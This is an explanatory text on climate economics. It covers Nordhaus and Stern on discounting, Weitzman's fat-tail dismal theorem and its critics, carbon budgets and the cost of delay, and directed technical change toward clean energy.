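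A lower discount rate also contributed to the increase. Nordhaus had lowered *η* from 2 to 1.45 by 2016. Barrage and Nordhaus then cut *δ* from 1.5 to 1 percent and raised *η* slightly, to 1.5, because market interest rates had fallen. With growth at 2 percent, these changes take the Ramsey rate from 5.5 percent to 4.4 and then to 4. Nordhaus never accepted Stern's ethical argument, but he moved part of the way towards Stern's number by following the market. The gap is still large. *Comprehensive evidence implies a higher social cost of CO2* (2022) used a rate of 2 percent, along with newer damage estimates, and put the damage from a tonne of CO2 at $185.

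The other main reason for the rise after 2016 was a higher damage estimate, which Barrage and Nordhaus describe as almost twice the earlier one. For 3°C of warming, they started with a loss of 1.6 percent of output, based on the studies they reviewed. They then added 1 percent for tipping points, such as the collapse of an ice sheet, and 0.5 percent, by their own judgement, for effects nobody has reliably measured. Nearly half of the total comes from risks the standard studies leave out. Barrage and Nordhaus fitted their damage equation to warming between 1°C and 4°C, and they warn against relying on it at higher temperatures, where the evidence is very limited.

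## Weitzman's argument from catastrophic tails

Barrage and Nordhaus warned against relying on their damage equation above 4°C of warming, but Weitzman thought the case for cutting emissions depended largely on what might happen at those temperatures. In *Fat-Tailed Uncertainty in the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2011), he noted that 10°C of warming reduces output by only 19 percent in the 2008 version of DICE. If the economy grows by 2 percent a year for two centuries, that loss leaves people 44 times as rich as today instead of 55 times. He contrasted this with Steven Sherwood and Matthew Huber's study of how much heat the human body can survive. With 11 or 12°C of warming, more than half of today's population would live in places where, at least once a year, about six hours of exposure would kill them. Weitzman acknowledged that Nordhaus had never meant his equation for such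 temperatures, but anyone searching for the best policy has to assume something about the damage they would cause.

### Thin and fat tails

How much such outcomes matter depends partly on how quickly their probability falls as they become more extreme. It falls exponentially or faster in a thin tail, and more slowly than exponentially in a fat tail. The normal distribution, or bell curve, has thin tails. It gives only a 0.13 percent chance of a value more than three standard deviations above the average (Conte and Kelly, 2021).

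Pindyck (2010), in *Fat Tails, Thin Tails, and Climate Change Policy*, compared two distributions for warming by the end of the century. The chance that warming exceeds *T* degrees is

thin tail: e^(−*T*/2)

fat tail: (1 + *T*)^(−4/3)

He chose the numbers so that both give about a 10 percent chance of more than 4.5°C.

| Warming of at least | Thin tail | Fat tail | Fat divided by thin |
|---|---|---|---|
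| 4.5°C | 10.5% | 10.3% | 1 |
| 6°C | 5.0% | 7.5% | 1.5 |
| 10°C | 0.67% | 4.1% | 6 |
| 15°C | 0.055% | 2.5% | 45 |
| 20°C | 0.0045% | 1.7% | about 380 |

With the thin tail, the probability halves with every further 1.4 degrees. The fat tail declines more slowly, so the 4.1 percent chance of exceeding 10°C takes another 7.5 degrees to halve, and more than 12 beyond that to halve again. Pindyck knew of no data that could show which distribution was right.

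In *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, Weitzman (2009) guessed that if governments tightened climate policy only gradually, the world had a 5 percent chance of eventually warming by more than 10°C and a 1 percent chance of more than 20°C. He started from 22 studies of climate sensitivity, which on average gave a 5 percent chance of more than 7°C. He then added 0.067 to the feedback factor *f* to allow for the carbon that warming might release from frozen soils and other natural stores. In Roe and Baker's formula, 1.2 / (1 − *f*), this small addition raises 7°C to about 11.5°C.

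Later evidence makes such extremes look less likely. Applying the same adjustment to 5°C, the upper limit of the IPCC's 90 percent range in 2021, gives only about 7°C. Weitzman called his figures "unbelievably crude ballpark estimates", and his theoretical argument does not depend on them.

### How limited data lead to an infinite loss

Weitzman called that argument the dismal theorem. Let *y* be the logarithmic growth of consumption between today and roughly two centuries from now, net of climate damage. In the simplest case, *y* follows a normal distribution with a known mean and an unknown standard deviation. People can estimate the standard deviation only from a limited number of observations, which Weitzman loosely compares to the results of scientific and economic studies. People can learn a good deal about ordinary outcomes this way, but the observations include few catastrophes, so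 they can't rule out a very large standard deviation.

Averaging over the possible spreads makes extreme outcomes more likely. If the standard deviation is known to be 1, the chance that *y* falls more than 5 below its average is about 1 in 3.5 million. If the standard deviation is equally likely to be 0.5 or 1.5, it still averages 1, but the chance rises to about 1 in 4,700, and nearly all of that comes from the 1.5 case. Weitzman's planner cannot rule out any spread, however wide, and so has to average over all of them. The result is Student's *t* distribution, which looks like a bell curve in the middle but has fat tails. The tails get thinner with more observations but remain fat after any finite number of them.

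The value of an extra unit of consumption also rises as people get poorer. With *η* at 2, it is 10,000 times today's value when consumption has fallen to 1 percent. In terms of *y*, it is e^(−*ηy*), and its average over all outcomes is

∫ e^(−*ηy*) *f*(*y*) d*y*

where *f*(*y*) is now the probability density of *y*. As *y* falls, the value of consumption grows exponentially, while the probability in a fat tail shrinks only like a power of *y*. Far enough out, the value grows faster than the probability shrinks, so the average is infinite. With a normal distribution and a known spread, the probability shrinks faster and the average is finite.

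If the average is infinite, a planner would give up almost anything today to guarantee one more unit of consumption in the future. No finite discount rate changes this, since a fraction of infinity is still infinite. Weitzman therefore thought Nordhaus and Stern's dispute over discount rates might matter less than how bad a climate catastrophe could be.

### The bound on catastrophe

The infinite value comes from consumption levels so close to zero that everyone would already have died. Weitzman therefore set a floor under consumption. He derived it from a number, *λ*, the rate at which a society would trade consumption for a lower risk of its own destruction. With *λ* at 100, the society would give up about 1 percent of its consumption to lower that risk by 1 in 10,000. People's choices about risks to their own lives imply that one statistical life is worth roughly 100 times yearly consumption.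 Weitzman presumed that the figure for civilisation was much higher, but he didn't know how much higher.

With *η* at 2, the floor is 1 / (1 + *λ*) of today's consumption. If a catastrophe has probability *q*, the share of consumption that society would give up to remove it is

*qλ* / (1 + *qλ*)

| *λ* | Lowest possible consumption, compared with today | Share given up if *q* is 0.5% | Share given up if *q* is 0.05% |
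|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1% | 33% | 5% |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 83% | 33% |
| 10,000 | 0.01% | 98% | 83% |

Only the product of *q* and *λ* matters, so a tenfold error in the value of civilisation changes the answer as much as a tenfold error in the probability of losing it. Any finite *λ* makes the value of protecting the future finite, but for any given amount of evidence, that value still rises without limit as *λ* rises, which is how Weitzman states his theorem. More evidence about the climate helps only after someone has chosen a value for *λ*.

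Weitzman thought economists who left catastrophic outcomes out of their models should have to explain why those outcomes didn't matter. He also wanted more research into the worst cases and less into refining the central estimates, but he did not recommend spending nearly everything on the climate.

### What the critics disputed

In *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events* (2010), Nordhaus argued that the theorem requires special conditions beyond a fat tail. If the chance of consumption falling below a fraction *c* of today's level is proportional to *c*^*a*, the average value of an extra unit of consumption is finite whenever *η* is less than *a*. Nordhaus estimated *a* from declines in output per person in 188 countries between 1950 and 2007. He got about 4 for disasters in general and 2.4 for the very worst, so with *η* at 2 the average would be finite. However, most of these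 countries had neighbours that could still trade with them or send aid, so their history is weak evidence about a catastrophe that strikes everyone.

Nordhaus also objected that Weitzman's reasoning would apply to absurdly small risks. Suppose an asteroid large enough to cause human extinction might hit the Earth, and deflecting it would cost $10 trillion. If the loss from extinction is infinite, the world should pay even if the probability of impact is 1 in 10 billion, or any smaller number above zero. He thought it more realistic to treat the loss as extremely large but finite.

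Weitzman replied to an earlier version of this criticism in *Reactions to the Nordhaus Critique* (2009), pointing out that Nordhaus uses the same kind of utility function in DICE. If that function gives absurd answers near zero consumption, Nordhaus's results may also depend on an arbitrary choice. Weitzman had already argued that climate change differs from asteroids because astronomers know a lot about orbits and past collisions. By his rough estimate, a climate catastrophe in the next two centuries was thousands of times more likely than the impact of a very large asteroid. That is a good reason to worry more about the climate than about asteroids, but it does not justify the infinite version of the theorem, which implies that avoiding any nonzero risk of extinction is worth spending any amount of money.

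Another way to remove the infinity is to truncate the distribution, giving zero probability to anything beyond some limit. Nordhaus reports that Christopher Costello and three colleagues showed rigorously in 2010 that a finite upper limit on climate sensitivity is enough. Nordhaus used 400,000 years of Antarctic ice-core data to suggest a limit of about 12°C. Weitzman answered that a limit on temperature does not usefully limit the harm, because nobody knows how bad 12°C of warming would be.

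They also disagreed about the 22 sensitivity studies. Nordhaus said averaging their upper limits exaggerated the tail, because combining independent studies should narrow the range. Weitzman replied that averaging made sense because the studies used different models. Sherwood's group later combined independent evidence, much as Nordhaus had recommended, and found only about a 5 percent chance of a sensitivity above 4.7°C.

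Pindyck accepted that the value of an extra unit of consumption becomes very large as consumption approaches zero, but not that it becomes infinite. In his illustration, warming of *T* degrees leaves consumption at 1 / (1 + *T*) of its original level. With *η* at 2, an extra unit is worth (1 + *T*)² times as much as with no warming. He assumed this value stops rising at some temperature. The table applies his formulas to different choices of that temperature.

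| Value of an extra unit stops rising at | Average value, thin tail | Average value, fat tail |
|---|---|---|
| 8°C | 12.2 | 11.0 |
| 10°C | 12.7 | 12.8 |
| 20°C | 13.0 | 20.8 |
| 50°C | 13.0 | 39 |
| Never | 13.0 | infinite |

If the value stops rising at 8°C, the thin-tailed distribution gives the stronger case for cutting emissions. It makes warming between 2°C and 4°C more likely, and these moderate outcomes matter more once the extremes no longer dominate. The case for strong policy therefore does not require a fat tail. The numbers are only illustrative, because in Pindyck's formula 2°C of warming destroys two-thirds of consumption.

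The table also supports Weitzman's main reply to his critics. He called the infinity a "side show" that had distracted them from how much the answer depends on where the modeller puts the limit. Raising the limit from 20°C to 50°C nearly doubles the value with a fat tail but makes no visible difference with a thin one. He added that a policymaker who gives equal credence to a fat-tailed and a thin-tailed analysis should lean towards the fat-tailed one, because ignoring a real fat tail is the worse mistake. In Pindyck's example, that advice holds only if catastrophes can get much worse than 10°C of warming.

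By 2011 the disagreement between Weitzman and Nordhaus had narrowed. In *The Economics of Tail Events with an Application to Climate Change* (2011), Nordhaus concluded that tail events need careful analysis and that there is no universal rule for when to use cost-benefit analysis. Weitzman still considered cost-benefit analysis indispensable, but wanted economists to show how their results changed with different assumptions about extremes.

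### Several catastrophes at once

Weitzman listed other possible catastrophes, including pandemics, asteroids, biotechnology, nuclear proliferation and "runaway computer systems", and suggested that each might deserve its own analysis. Ian Martin and Robert Pindyck showed in *Averting Catastrophes* (2015) that separate analyses can give the wrong answer.

In their model, each catastrophe would permanently destroy some share of consumption, and society can remove the threat by giving up a fixed share of consumption for ever. Let *w* be the share it would be willing to give up to remove one threat on its own, and *τ* the share that doing so costs. With *η* at 2, define

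*B* = *w* / (1 − *w*) and *K* = *τ* / (1 − *τ*)

for each threat. Society should choose the set of threats to remove that gives the largest value of

(1 + sum of the *B*s) / (product of the (1 + *K*)s)

In an invented example, society faces three identical threats. It would give up 20 percent of its consumption to remove any one of them, and removing each costs 15 percent. Removing each threat therefore passes a cost-benefit test when judged on its own.

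| Threats removed | Net gain, as a permanent increase in consumption |
|---|---|
| One | 6.3% |
| Two | 8.4% |
| Three | 7.5% |

Society should remove two of the threats and live with the third. Removing a threat makes people better off in the future on average, so protecting them from the next one is worth less, but each programme still takes 15 percent of what remains. Conversely, a threat that nobody can remove makes it more valuable to remove the others, because people can expect to be poorer.

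These interactions matter most when the programmes are expensive. If removing each threat in the example cost 2 percent, society should remove all three. The Stern Review estimated that limiting warming would cost about that much, so the existence of other catastrophes is a weak objection to climate policy at that cost. It is a much stronger objection to treating Weitzman's 83 percent as a budget, since society can't give up 83 percent of its consumption for several threats at once.

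### What the theorem implies about timing

Nordhaus noticed that the dismal theorem describes the expected loss from uncertainty but not how much any policy would reduce it. If the worst asteroids are too large to deflect, an enormous expected loss from asteroids is no reason to spend money on deflection. Similarly, if early and late emissions cuts both leave some chance of unlimited harm, the expected loss is infinite either way, and the theorem cannot show which is better.

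With a finite *λ*, the value of acting early depends on how much it lowers the probability of catastrophe. Suppose that *λ* is 100, *η* is 2 and early cuts would leave a 0.1 percent chance of catastrophe. If waiting would leave a 0.5 percent chance, society should be willing to give up 29 percent of its consumption to act early. But if a government that waits could correct course later and bring the chance down to 0.15 percent, acting early would be worth less than 5 percent of consumption, even though the catastrophe would be just as bad.

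Weitzman's two-date model leaves out the possibility of learning and mid-course correction. In 2009 he asked whether these might offset his theorem and said he did not know the full answer. Like Kolstad, he saw that both emissions and clean investment can be irreversible. Catastrophic warming would develop more slowly than some other disasters, which gives people more time to learn, but the climate also responds slowly to a change of course.

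By 2011 Weitzman was more firmly opposed to waiting. He wrote that if carbon dioxide left the air as quickly as sulphur dioxide does, a good policy might include waiting to see how bad the problem was and then correcting course. He rejected this approach because of calculations by Susan Solomon and colleagues of what would happen if all emissions suddenly stopped. As a rule of thumb, about 70 percent of the carbon dioxide above the pre-industrial level would remain after a century and about 40 percent after a thousand years. A peak of 800 parts per million would fall only to about 650 in the first century.

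Weitzman's fat-tailed distribution for climate sensitivity gives a 0.8 percent chance of eventually warming by at least 10°C if greenhouse gases stabilise at the equivalent of 500 parts per million of carbon dioxide, and a 4.8 percent chance if they stabilise at 800. A delay that leads to a higher final concentration therefore adds to the risk. Wigley, Richels and Edmonds compared early and late paths to the same concentration, so the tail is a much weaker objection to the delay they studied, provided that later governments make the steep cuts it requires.

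A fast way to cool the planet would also weaken the case for early cuts. Weitzman called for research into spraying reflective particles into the upper atmosphere as an emergency measure. He thought it looked cheap and effective but might have nasty side effects that nobody yet understood. If it worked safely, it would allow the late correction that emission cuts alone can't provide. Until someone shows that it does, delaying cuts in reliance on it adds a second poorly understood risk to the risk from warming.

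### Carbon prices that start high

Some economists have since estimated the value of insurance against climate catastrophe without assuming infinite losses. In *Declining CO2 price paths* (2019), Kent Daniel, Robert Litterman and Gernot Wagner used a method from finance. Investors pay more for an asset that does well in bad times, and emission cuts are such an asset if they prevent the most damage when people are poorest.

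In an invented example, one more tonne will turn out to do $20 of damage with probability 0.9 and $500 with probability 0.1. The average is $68. Suppose that people in the bad case are so much poorer that a dollar is worth three times as much to them. Ignoring interest, the right carbon price before anyone knows which case is true is

(0.9 × 20 × 1 + 0.1 × 500 × 3) / (0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 3) = $140

The extra $72 is an insurance premium, which disappears once people learn the truth and the price becomes either $20 or $500. The price therefore falls from $140 to $68 on average, even though it rises to $500 in one case out of ten.

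Daniel and colleagues built this effect into a model in which the planner learns more about climate damage at each of several decision dates. They also used Epstein-Zin preferences, which separate dislike of risk from reluctance to sacrifice for a richer future. In the Ramsey rule, *η* measures both, so raising it to make the planner more cautious also raises the discount rate, which favours delay. When the two are separated, a more cautious planner sets a higher carbon price.

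In their results, the price starts high and is expected to fall, the opposite of Nordhaus's policy ramp. It falls because the insurance premium shrinks as the planner learns more and because technical progress makes emission cuts cheaper. Emissions can stay low as the price falls, since a lower price can lead to deeper cuts once clean technology is cheap. Bauer, Proistosescu and Wagner developed the approach further in *Carbon Dioxide as a Risky Asset* (2024), using evidence from the IPCC's latest assessment. They found that the risk of high damage in the distant future justifies strong near-term cuts, which supports strict temperature limits under a variety of assumptions.

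This is a better argument for acting early than the dismal theorem, because it puts a finite price on each year's emissions and lets the planner change course. It still depends on the modeller's estimates of how likely severe damage is and how poor it would leave people. The damage from each tonne grows with the economy, as in DICE, so the price falls only if learning and cheaper technology outweigh that growth.

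The decline also depends on when the uncertainty is resolved. If learning stays as slow as it has been, the insurance premium will last longer, and the carbon price should stay high for longer. The first governments to act would then have to introduce a high price at once.

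## Carbon budgets and the arithmetic of delay

Daniel, Litterman and Wagner, like Nordhaus, use a model to work out how much warming to accept. Governments have mostly chosen a limit first, such as 2°C, and then asked what meeting it requires. In 2009 three groups of climate scientists published results that convert such a limit into a carbon budget, the total carbon dioxide the world can still emit while keeping warming below the limit.

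### Why the total matters and the timing does not

All three groups found that peak warming depends closely on total carbon dioxide emissions and very little on their timing. Myles Allen's team at Oxford estimated that a trillion tonnes of carbon, or 3.67 trillion tonnes of carbon dioxide, would most likely warm the planet by 2°C, with a range of 1.3 to 3.9°C. According to *Save 'trillionth tonne' warn Oxford scientists* (2009), the team concluded that emitting more slowly would not prevent dangerous warming unless the world phased out emissions altogether.

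Matthews, Gillett and colleagues (2009), in *The proportionality of global warming to cumulative carbon emissions*, noted that a pulse of carbon dioxide causes roughly constant warming for decades to centuries. The warming persists even though oceans and plants keep removing the gas from the air, because the oceans also absorb less heat as they warm. Their heat uptake keeps the surface cooler than it would otherwise be. This cooling influence weakens at about the same pace as the warming influence of the carbon dioxide, so the two changes roughly cancel out.

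A similar coincidence means that each tonne of carbon dioxide emitted causes about the same warming, however much is already in the air. At higher concentrations, an extra tonne in the air traps less heat, but oceans and plants absorb a smaller share of each tonne emitted, so more of it stays in the air.

Science 2.0's *What is your yardstick for climate change?* reports that Matthews and colleagues estimated 1.5°C of warming per trillion tonnes of carbon, with a range of 1.0 to 2.1°C. That is about 0.41°C per trillion tonnes of carbon dioxide. In 2021 the IPCC's best estimate for the same amount of carbon dioxide was 0.45°C, with a likely range of 0.27 to 0.63°C.

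To stop further warming from carbon dioxide, the world has to bring its net emissions of the gas close to zero. Holding its concentration in the atmosphere steady would not be enough, because the oceans would go on warming for a long time.

The finding also removed one of Wigley, Richels and Edmonds's four reasons for delay, which was that oceans and plants have more time to absorb early emissions. That extra time allows larger total emissions under a limit on concentration in a given year, but under a limit on peak temperature the allowable total stays about the same because the oceans also have more time to warm. The finding did not affect the other three reasons.

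### How delay shortens the transition

Suppose the world has a budget *B*, emits *E* a year and reduces its emissions in a straight line to zero over *T* years. It emits *E*/2 a year on average, so its total emissions are *ET*/2. Setting this equal to the budget gives

*T* = 2*B* / *E*

At the start of 2020, the IPCC's budget for an even chance of staying below 1.5°C was 500 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide. Emissions were about 40 billion tonnes a year, so the world could stay within the budget by cutting them to zero in a straight line over 25 years. After five more years of unchanged emissions, 300 billion tonnes would be left, and the same straight-line cut would have to take 15 years. Five years of delay would therefore shorten the transition by ten years, because the cuts would start five years later and have to finish five years earlier to make up for the extra emissions.

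Emissions could instead fall by the same percentage every year. If they are *E* in the first year and then fall by a share *k* each year, they eventually add up to *E*/*k*. The yearly cut required to stay within a budget *B* is therefore *E*/*B*.

| Years of delay | Budget left, billion tonnes | Years to reach zero in a straight line | Yearly cut if the percentage is constant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 500 | 25 | 8% |
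| 5 | 300 | 15 | 13% |
| 10 | 100 | 5 | 40% |
| 12.5 | 0 | 0 | impossible |

The second five years of delay do far more harm than the first, because a 5-year transition would force owners to scrap most of their power stations and vehicles early. In Ha-Duong, Grubb and Hourcade's cost formula, shortening the transition from 25 years to 15 nearly triples the part of the cost that depends on speed.

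### When a target goes out of reach

In *The closing door of climate targets* (2013), Thomas Stocker, a climate scientist at the University of Bern, asked how long each temperature limit would remain achievable. He assumed that emissions grow at a constant rate until a worldwide programme to cut them begins, and then fall at a constant rate. Skeptical Science's *Forks in the Road* applies his method with growth of 1.8 percent a year. Growth in emissions makes delay worse than in the table above, because the budget shrinks faster and the cuts start from a higher level.

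According to extracts in Energy Skeptic's *Climate Change deadlines*, Stocker found that staying below 2°C required emissions cuts of almost 3.2 percent a year starting in 2020, or more than twice that starting in 2032. Stocker also considered what would happen if cuts could not exceed about 5 percent a year, which economic models suggested was the feasible maximum.

| Warming limit | Last year to start with no cap on speed | Last year to start with cuts of at most 5% a year |
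|---|---|---|
| 1.5°C | 2028 | before 2012 |
| 2°C | 2044 | 2027 |
| 2.5°C | not given | 2040 |

For 2°C, the cap brings the deadline forward by 17 years, to 2027. Much of the physical budget would still remain then, but emissions could no longer fall fast enough to stay within it. The 5 percent cap is an economic judgement, and a breakthrough in clean technology could raise it.

Stocker (2015), in *Implications of Climate Science for Negotiators*, repeated the exercise and found that emissions would have to fall by 4.4 percent a year if cuts began at once, and by more than 25 percent a year if they began 15 years later. These rates are higher partly because the budget also allows for gases such as methane. He calculated that each decade of delay raises the warming target achievable with the same effort by about 0.4°C, so that in ten years keeping warming below 2.5°C would be as hard as keeping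 it below 2°C was then. Observed warming had been two to six times slower than this, so people who judge the urgency by observed warming will underestimate it.

Emissions have since grown more slowly than Stocker assumed. They rose by an average of 0.3 percent a year over the past decade, according to Portfolio's *Megtorpanó kibocsátás, gyorsuló melegedés* (2026). If emissions stay level at 43 billion tonnes a year, starting the same rate of cuts ten years later adds about 430 billion tonnes. At the IPCC's central estimate, that is about 0.2°C of warming, half of Stocker's figure.

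### How much is left

The Global Carbon Project, an international research group, updates the budgets every year. In *Fossil CO2 emissions decrease in 2026* (2026), it projects total carbon dioxide emissions of 43.3 billion tonnes for the year. Portfolio gives its estimates of what remains from the start of 2027, and the last three columns are calculated from them.

| Warming limit | Budget left, billion tonnes | Years at 2026 emissions | Years to reach zero in a straight line | Yearly cut if the percentage is constant |
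|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5°C | 150 | 3.5 | 7 | 29% |
| 1.7°C | 510 | 12 | 24 | 8.5% |
| 2°C | 1,035 | 24 | 48 | 4.2% |

Limiting warming to 1.7°C now requires roughly the same transition as limiting it to 1.5°C did in 2020. For 2°C, the required cut is still below Stocker's 5 percent cap, but would reach it around the end of 2030 if emissions stayed level. That is a few years later than his deadline, though the comparison is rough because he counted only warming from carbon dioxide and used a different estimate of warming per tonne.

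Scientists' estimates of the budget also change for reasons other than emissions. A year earlier, the Global Carbon Project estimated 170, 525 and 1,055 billion tonnes for the same three limits. The world then emitted about 43 billion tonnes, but the estimates fell by only 15 to 20 billion. In *Indicators of Global Climate Change 2025*, Forster, Walsh and colleagues (2026) estimated 130 billion tonnes for 1.5°C from the start of 2026, the same as their estimate a year earlier. Climate Change Tracker's *Current Remaining Carbon Budget and Trajectory* (2026) explains that the estimate did not change because a reassessment of warming so far had largely offset another year's emissions.

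Over a longer period, however, revisions have lowered the budget. Forster and colleagues' estimate for 1.5°C is 370 billion tonnes lower than the IPCC's for 2020, but the world emitted only about 250 billion tonnes in the six years from 2020. Much of the remaining difference comes from changes in the estimates, including a higher figure for how much the planet has already warmed.

The remaining carbon budget is sensitive to small errors in estimates of past warming. Forster and colleagues start with human-caused warming of 1.24°C, the average for 2016 to 2025, and allow 0.10°C for future warming from other gases. This leaves 0.16°C before the planet reaches 1.5°C. At 0.45°C of warming per 1,000 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide, that allows about 360 billion tonnes from the middle of that decade. They then subtract 213 billion tonnes for emissions since the midpoint and 7 billion for effects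 such as thawing permafrost. An error of 0.01°C in the estimate of past warming changes the result by 22 billion tonnes, or about half a year of emissions.

The same calculation leaves about 370 billion tonnes with the IPCC's low estimate of warming per tonne, and about 30 billion with its high estimate. Climate Change Tracker gives 30 billion tonnes for an 83 percent chance of staying below 1.5°C, an amount the world used up in 2026. A government therefore has to decide how much risk to accept before it can say how much time is left.

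Meinshausen and colleagues had made this choice explicit in *Greenhouse-gas emission targets for limiting global warming to 2 °C* (2009). They ran nearly a thousand emissions paths through a simple climate model with many combinations of uncertain settings, and counted how often warming exceeded 2°C.

| Carbon dioxide emitted from 2000 to 2049, billion tonnes | Chance of exceeding 2°C | Year the budget runs out at 2006 emissions |
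|---|---|---|
| 890 | 20% | 2024 |
| 1,000 | 25% | 2027 |
| 1,440 | 50% | 2039 |

Accepting a 50 percent chance of failure instead of 20 percent made the budget last 15 years longer. These chances are uncertain. With other published estimates of climate sensitivity, the 25 percent in the middle row could be anything from 10 to 42 percent. The budget in the last row would run out in 2039. The Global Carbon Project's newer budget for 2°C would last until about 2050 at current emissions, though the older budget covered only emissions up to 2049.

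Meinshausen and colleagues also estimated that burning all proven reserves of coal, oil and gas would release about 2,800 billion tonnes. Running out of fossil fuels would therefore not keep the world within any of these budgets.

### Other gases, carbon removal and overshoot

Carbon budgets apply to carbon dioxide because so much of it stays in the air for centuries. Most methane breaks down within a couple of decades, so its warming depends mainly on recent emissions. Delaying methane cuts causes extra warming, but a later government can undo much of that warming by cutting methane emissions. It can't do the same with carbon dioxide. Cutting other gases also enlarges the carbon budget. If the world halved the 0.10°C of warming that Forster and colleagues allow for those gases, it could emit another 110 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide, or two and a half years' worth at the current rate.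 If it cut those gases less than expected, the budget would shrink.

A carbon budget is not strictly final, because people can remove carbon dioxide from the air by planting forests or by capturing it and storing it underground. The world could therefore exceed a temperature limit for some decades and then return to it, which climate scientists call overshoot. According to Portfolio, the UN Environment Programme concluded in 2026 that staying below 1.5°C without considerable overshoot was no longer possible.

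Reversing 0.1°C of overshoot would mean removing about 220 billion tonnes of CO2, or five years of current emissions, after the world had reached net zero. Even that figure assumes that removing a tonne cools the planet as much as emitting one warms it. Forster and colleagues consider this likely for small overshoots, but in some models it holds less well for large ones. Lowering the temperature also would not bring back species that went extinct during the overshoot.

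ZDFheute's *"Global Carbon Project": Weltweite CO2-Emissionen steigen* (2026) reports that removal technologies still play only a tiny role. It also cites UN estimates that returning to 1.5°C by 2100 would require greenhouse gas emissions to fall by 18 percent between 2025 and 2030 and by 45 percent by 2035. Countries' plans, if fully carried out, would cut them by at most 8 percent by 2030 and 15 percent by 2035. A plan that relies on overshoot resembles the late path of the 1990s, except that later governments have to pay to remove carbon as well as to end emissions.

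### Who chooses the limit

The delay arithmetic depends on a fixed limit. In the example with 500 billion tonnes, a government that waits five years could still take 25 years to reach zero emissions if it accepts another 200 billion tonnes, which would add about 0.09°C of warming. Under Barrage and Nordhaus's damage equation, going from 2°C to 2.09°C costs an extra 0.13 percent of world output a year. A cost-benefit economist would compare that loss with the money saved by waiting, and might well accept the extra warming rather than compress the transition into 15 years.

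Schlesinger and Jiang's 1991 result is therefore easier to reconcile with Stocker's deadlines than it looks. A few years of delay make little difference to the temperature in 2100 if the later transition keeps its original pace, but the transition must be much faster if the temperature has to stay within a limit that is already close.

Climate science can't settle which comparison governments should use. A strict limit makes the most sense if damage rises abruptly at some temperature, but nobody has shown that this happens at exactly 1.5°C or 2°C. Meinshausen and colleagues wrote that 2°C could not be regarded as safe, and that small island states wanted a limit of 1.5°C. The carbon budget also depends on what governments choose to protect. Stocker's group found that adding limits on sea level rise, ocean acidification and losses of plant growth to a temperature limit reduced the budget by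 30 percent.

Delay does harm even without the fixed limit. If the world postponed its 25-year transition by five years six times in a row, warming would rise by 0.54°C. An increase from 2°C to 2.54°C would raise the yearly loss in Barrage and Nordhaus's equation from 1.4 to 2.2 percent of output.

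## How early policy steers clean technology

Policymakers have to weigh the damage from delay against the money it saves. Clean technology may get cheaper anyway, as advocates of waiting argued in the 1990s. If the cost of avoiding a tonne of carbon dioxide falls by 5 percent a year whatever governments do, a cut that costs $100 today will cost about $60 in ten years. Goulder, who argues for urgent policy, concedes that delay gives time to find cheaper methods. He thinks this makes up for only part of the damage from delay, but says nobody can put a number on it.

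This argument for waiting assumes that clean technology improves at the same pace under any policy. But researchers and companies mostly work on what pays, which depends on prices, market size and past progress. Economists call this theory directed technical change. While governments wait, better coal plants and petrol engines may pay more than better solar panels.

### Why research stays with the dirty technology

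*The Environment and Directed Technical Change* (Acemoglu, Aghion and colleagues, 2012) presents the best-known model of this process. In the model, the economy makes goods from a clean input and a dirty one, such as solar and coal power. In each five-year period, researchers choose whether to improve clean or dirty machines, and those who succeed earn the profits from the better machine.

Three forces determine which choice pays researchers more. The less advanced sector's input sells at a higher price, which attracts researchers to that sector. But the larger sector buys more machines, which also attracts them. Finally, each success improves an existing machine by a fixed percentage, so a researcher gains more by starting from a better one.

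The balance between these forces depends on the elasticity of substitution, *ε*, which measures how easily buyers can switch inputs. If the dirty input becomes 1 percent dearer relative to the clean one, buyers raise the ratio of clean to dirty by *ε* percent. When research is equally likely to succeed in both sectors, the profit from clean research relative to dirty research is roughly

(*A*c / *A*d)^((1 − *α*)(*ε* − 1))

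where *A*c and *A*d are the productivity of clean and dirty technology and *α*, set at one-third, is the share of income spent on machines. If *ε* is above 1, the exponent is positive and the more advanced sector attracts the researchers. Their work then widens its lead.

In the energy data behind the model, the world produced about 16 percent as much clean energy as dirty. With *ε* at 10, this implies that clean technology was 76 percent as productive as dirty technology and that clean research earned about 19 percent as much as dirty research. With *ε* at 3, the figures are 40 percent and 29 percent. Either way, no researcher in the model chooses clean technology without a policy, so waiting will not make it cheaper. The dirty sector grows until it causes a disaster, which Acemoglu and colleagues define as 6°C of warming.

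They also consider a version in which fossil fuels run short. Rising fuel prices then push researchers towards clean technology, and the market may avoid disaster without government intervention if clean and dirty inputs are close enough substitutes. But the world has far more coal, oil and gas than any of the carbon budgets allow it to burn, so this shift would probably come late.

### A temporary push

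A government can subsidise clean research until it is profitable without support. If every researcher switches to clean research and clean productivity grows by 2 percent a year, as in the model, clean technology catches up after about 14 years with *ε* at 10, or 46 years with *ε* at 3. At about that point, researchers prefer clean technology for the same reasons they once preferred dirty technology, and the government can end the subsidy.

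Emissions may still grow, because cheaper clean energy makes the economy richer, and a richer economy may use more of both inputs. With *α* at one-third, a temporary research subsidy can prevent disaster if *ε* is at least 1.5 and the environment is still in good enough condition. If *ε* is between 1 and 1.5, the government has to intervene permanently. If *ε* is below 1, the economy needs more of the dirty input to grow, and only an end to long-run growth prevents disaster.

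The best policy also includes a carbon tax, which reduces emissions while the research is under way. A government could redirect research with the tax alone, but with *ε* at 10 and Nordhaus's rate of time preference, the initial tax would have to be 40 times as high as in a policy that also subsidised research.

Delay does harm in this model beyond the extra emissions. During ten years of waiting, dirty technology improves by 2 percent a year and clean technology does not improve. Clean technology therefore starts catching up ten years later and takes ten years longer to do it. Acemoglu and colleagues calculated the total loss from delay, including environmental damage, as an equivalent percentage cut in consumption. They used Stern's and Nordhaus's rates of pure time preference, but set *η* at 2 in both cases.

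| Delay | *ε* = 10, time preference 0.1% | *ε* = 10, time preference 1.5% | *ε* = 3, time preference 0.1% | *ε* = 3, time preference 1.5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 8.50% | 0.69% | 2.30% | 0.04% |
| 20 years | 13.37% | 0.73% | 3.88% | 0.10% |
| 30 years | 16.49% | 0.79% | 5.52% | 0.20% |

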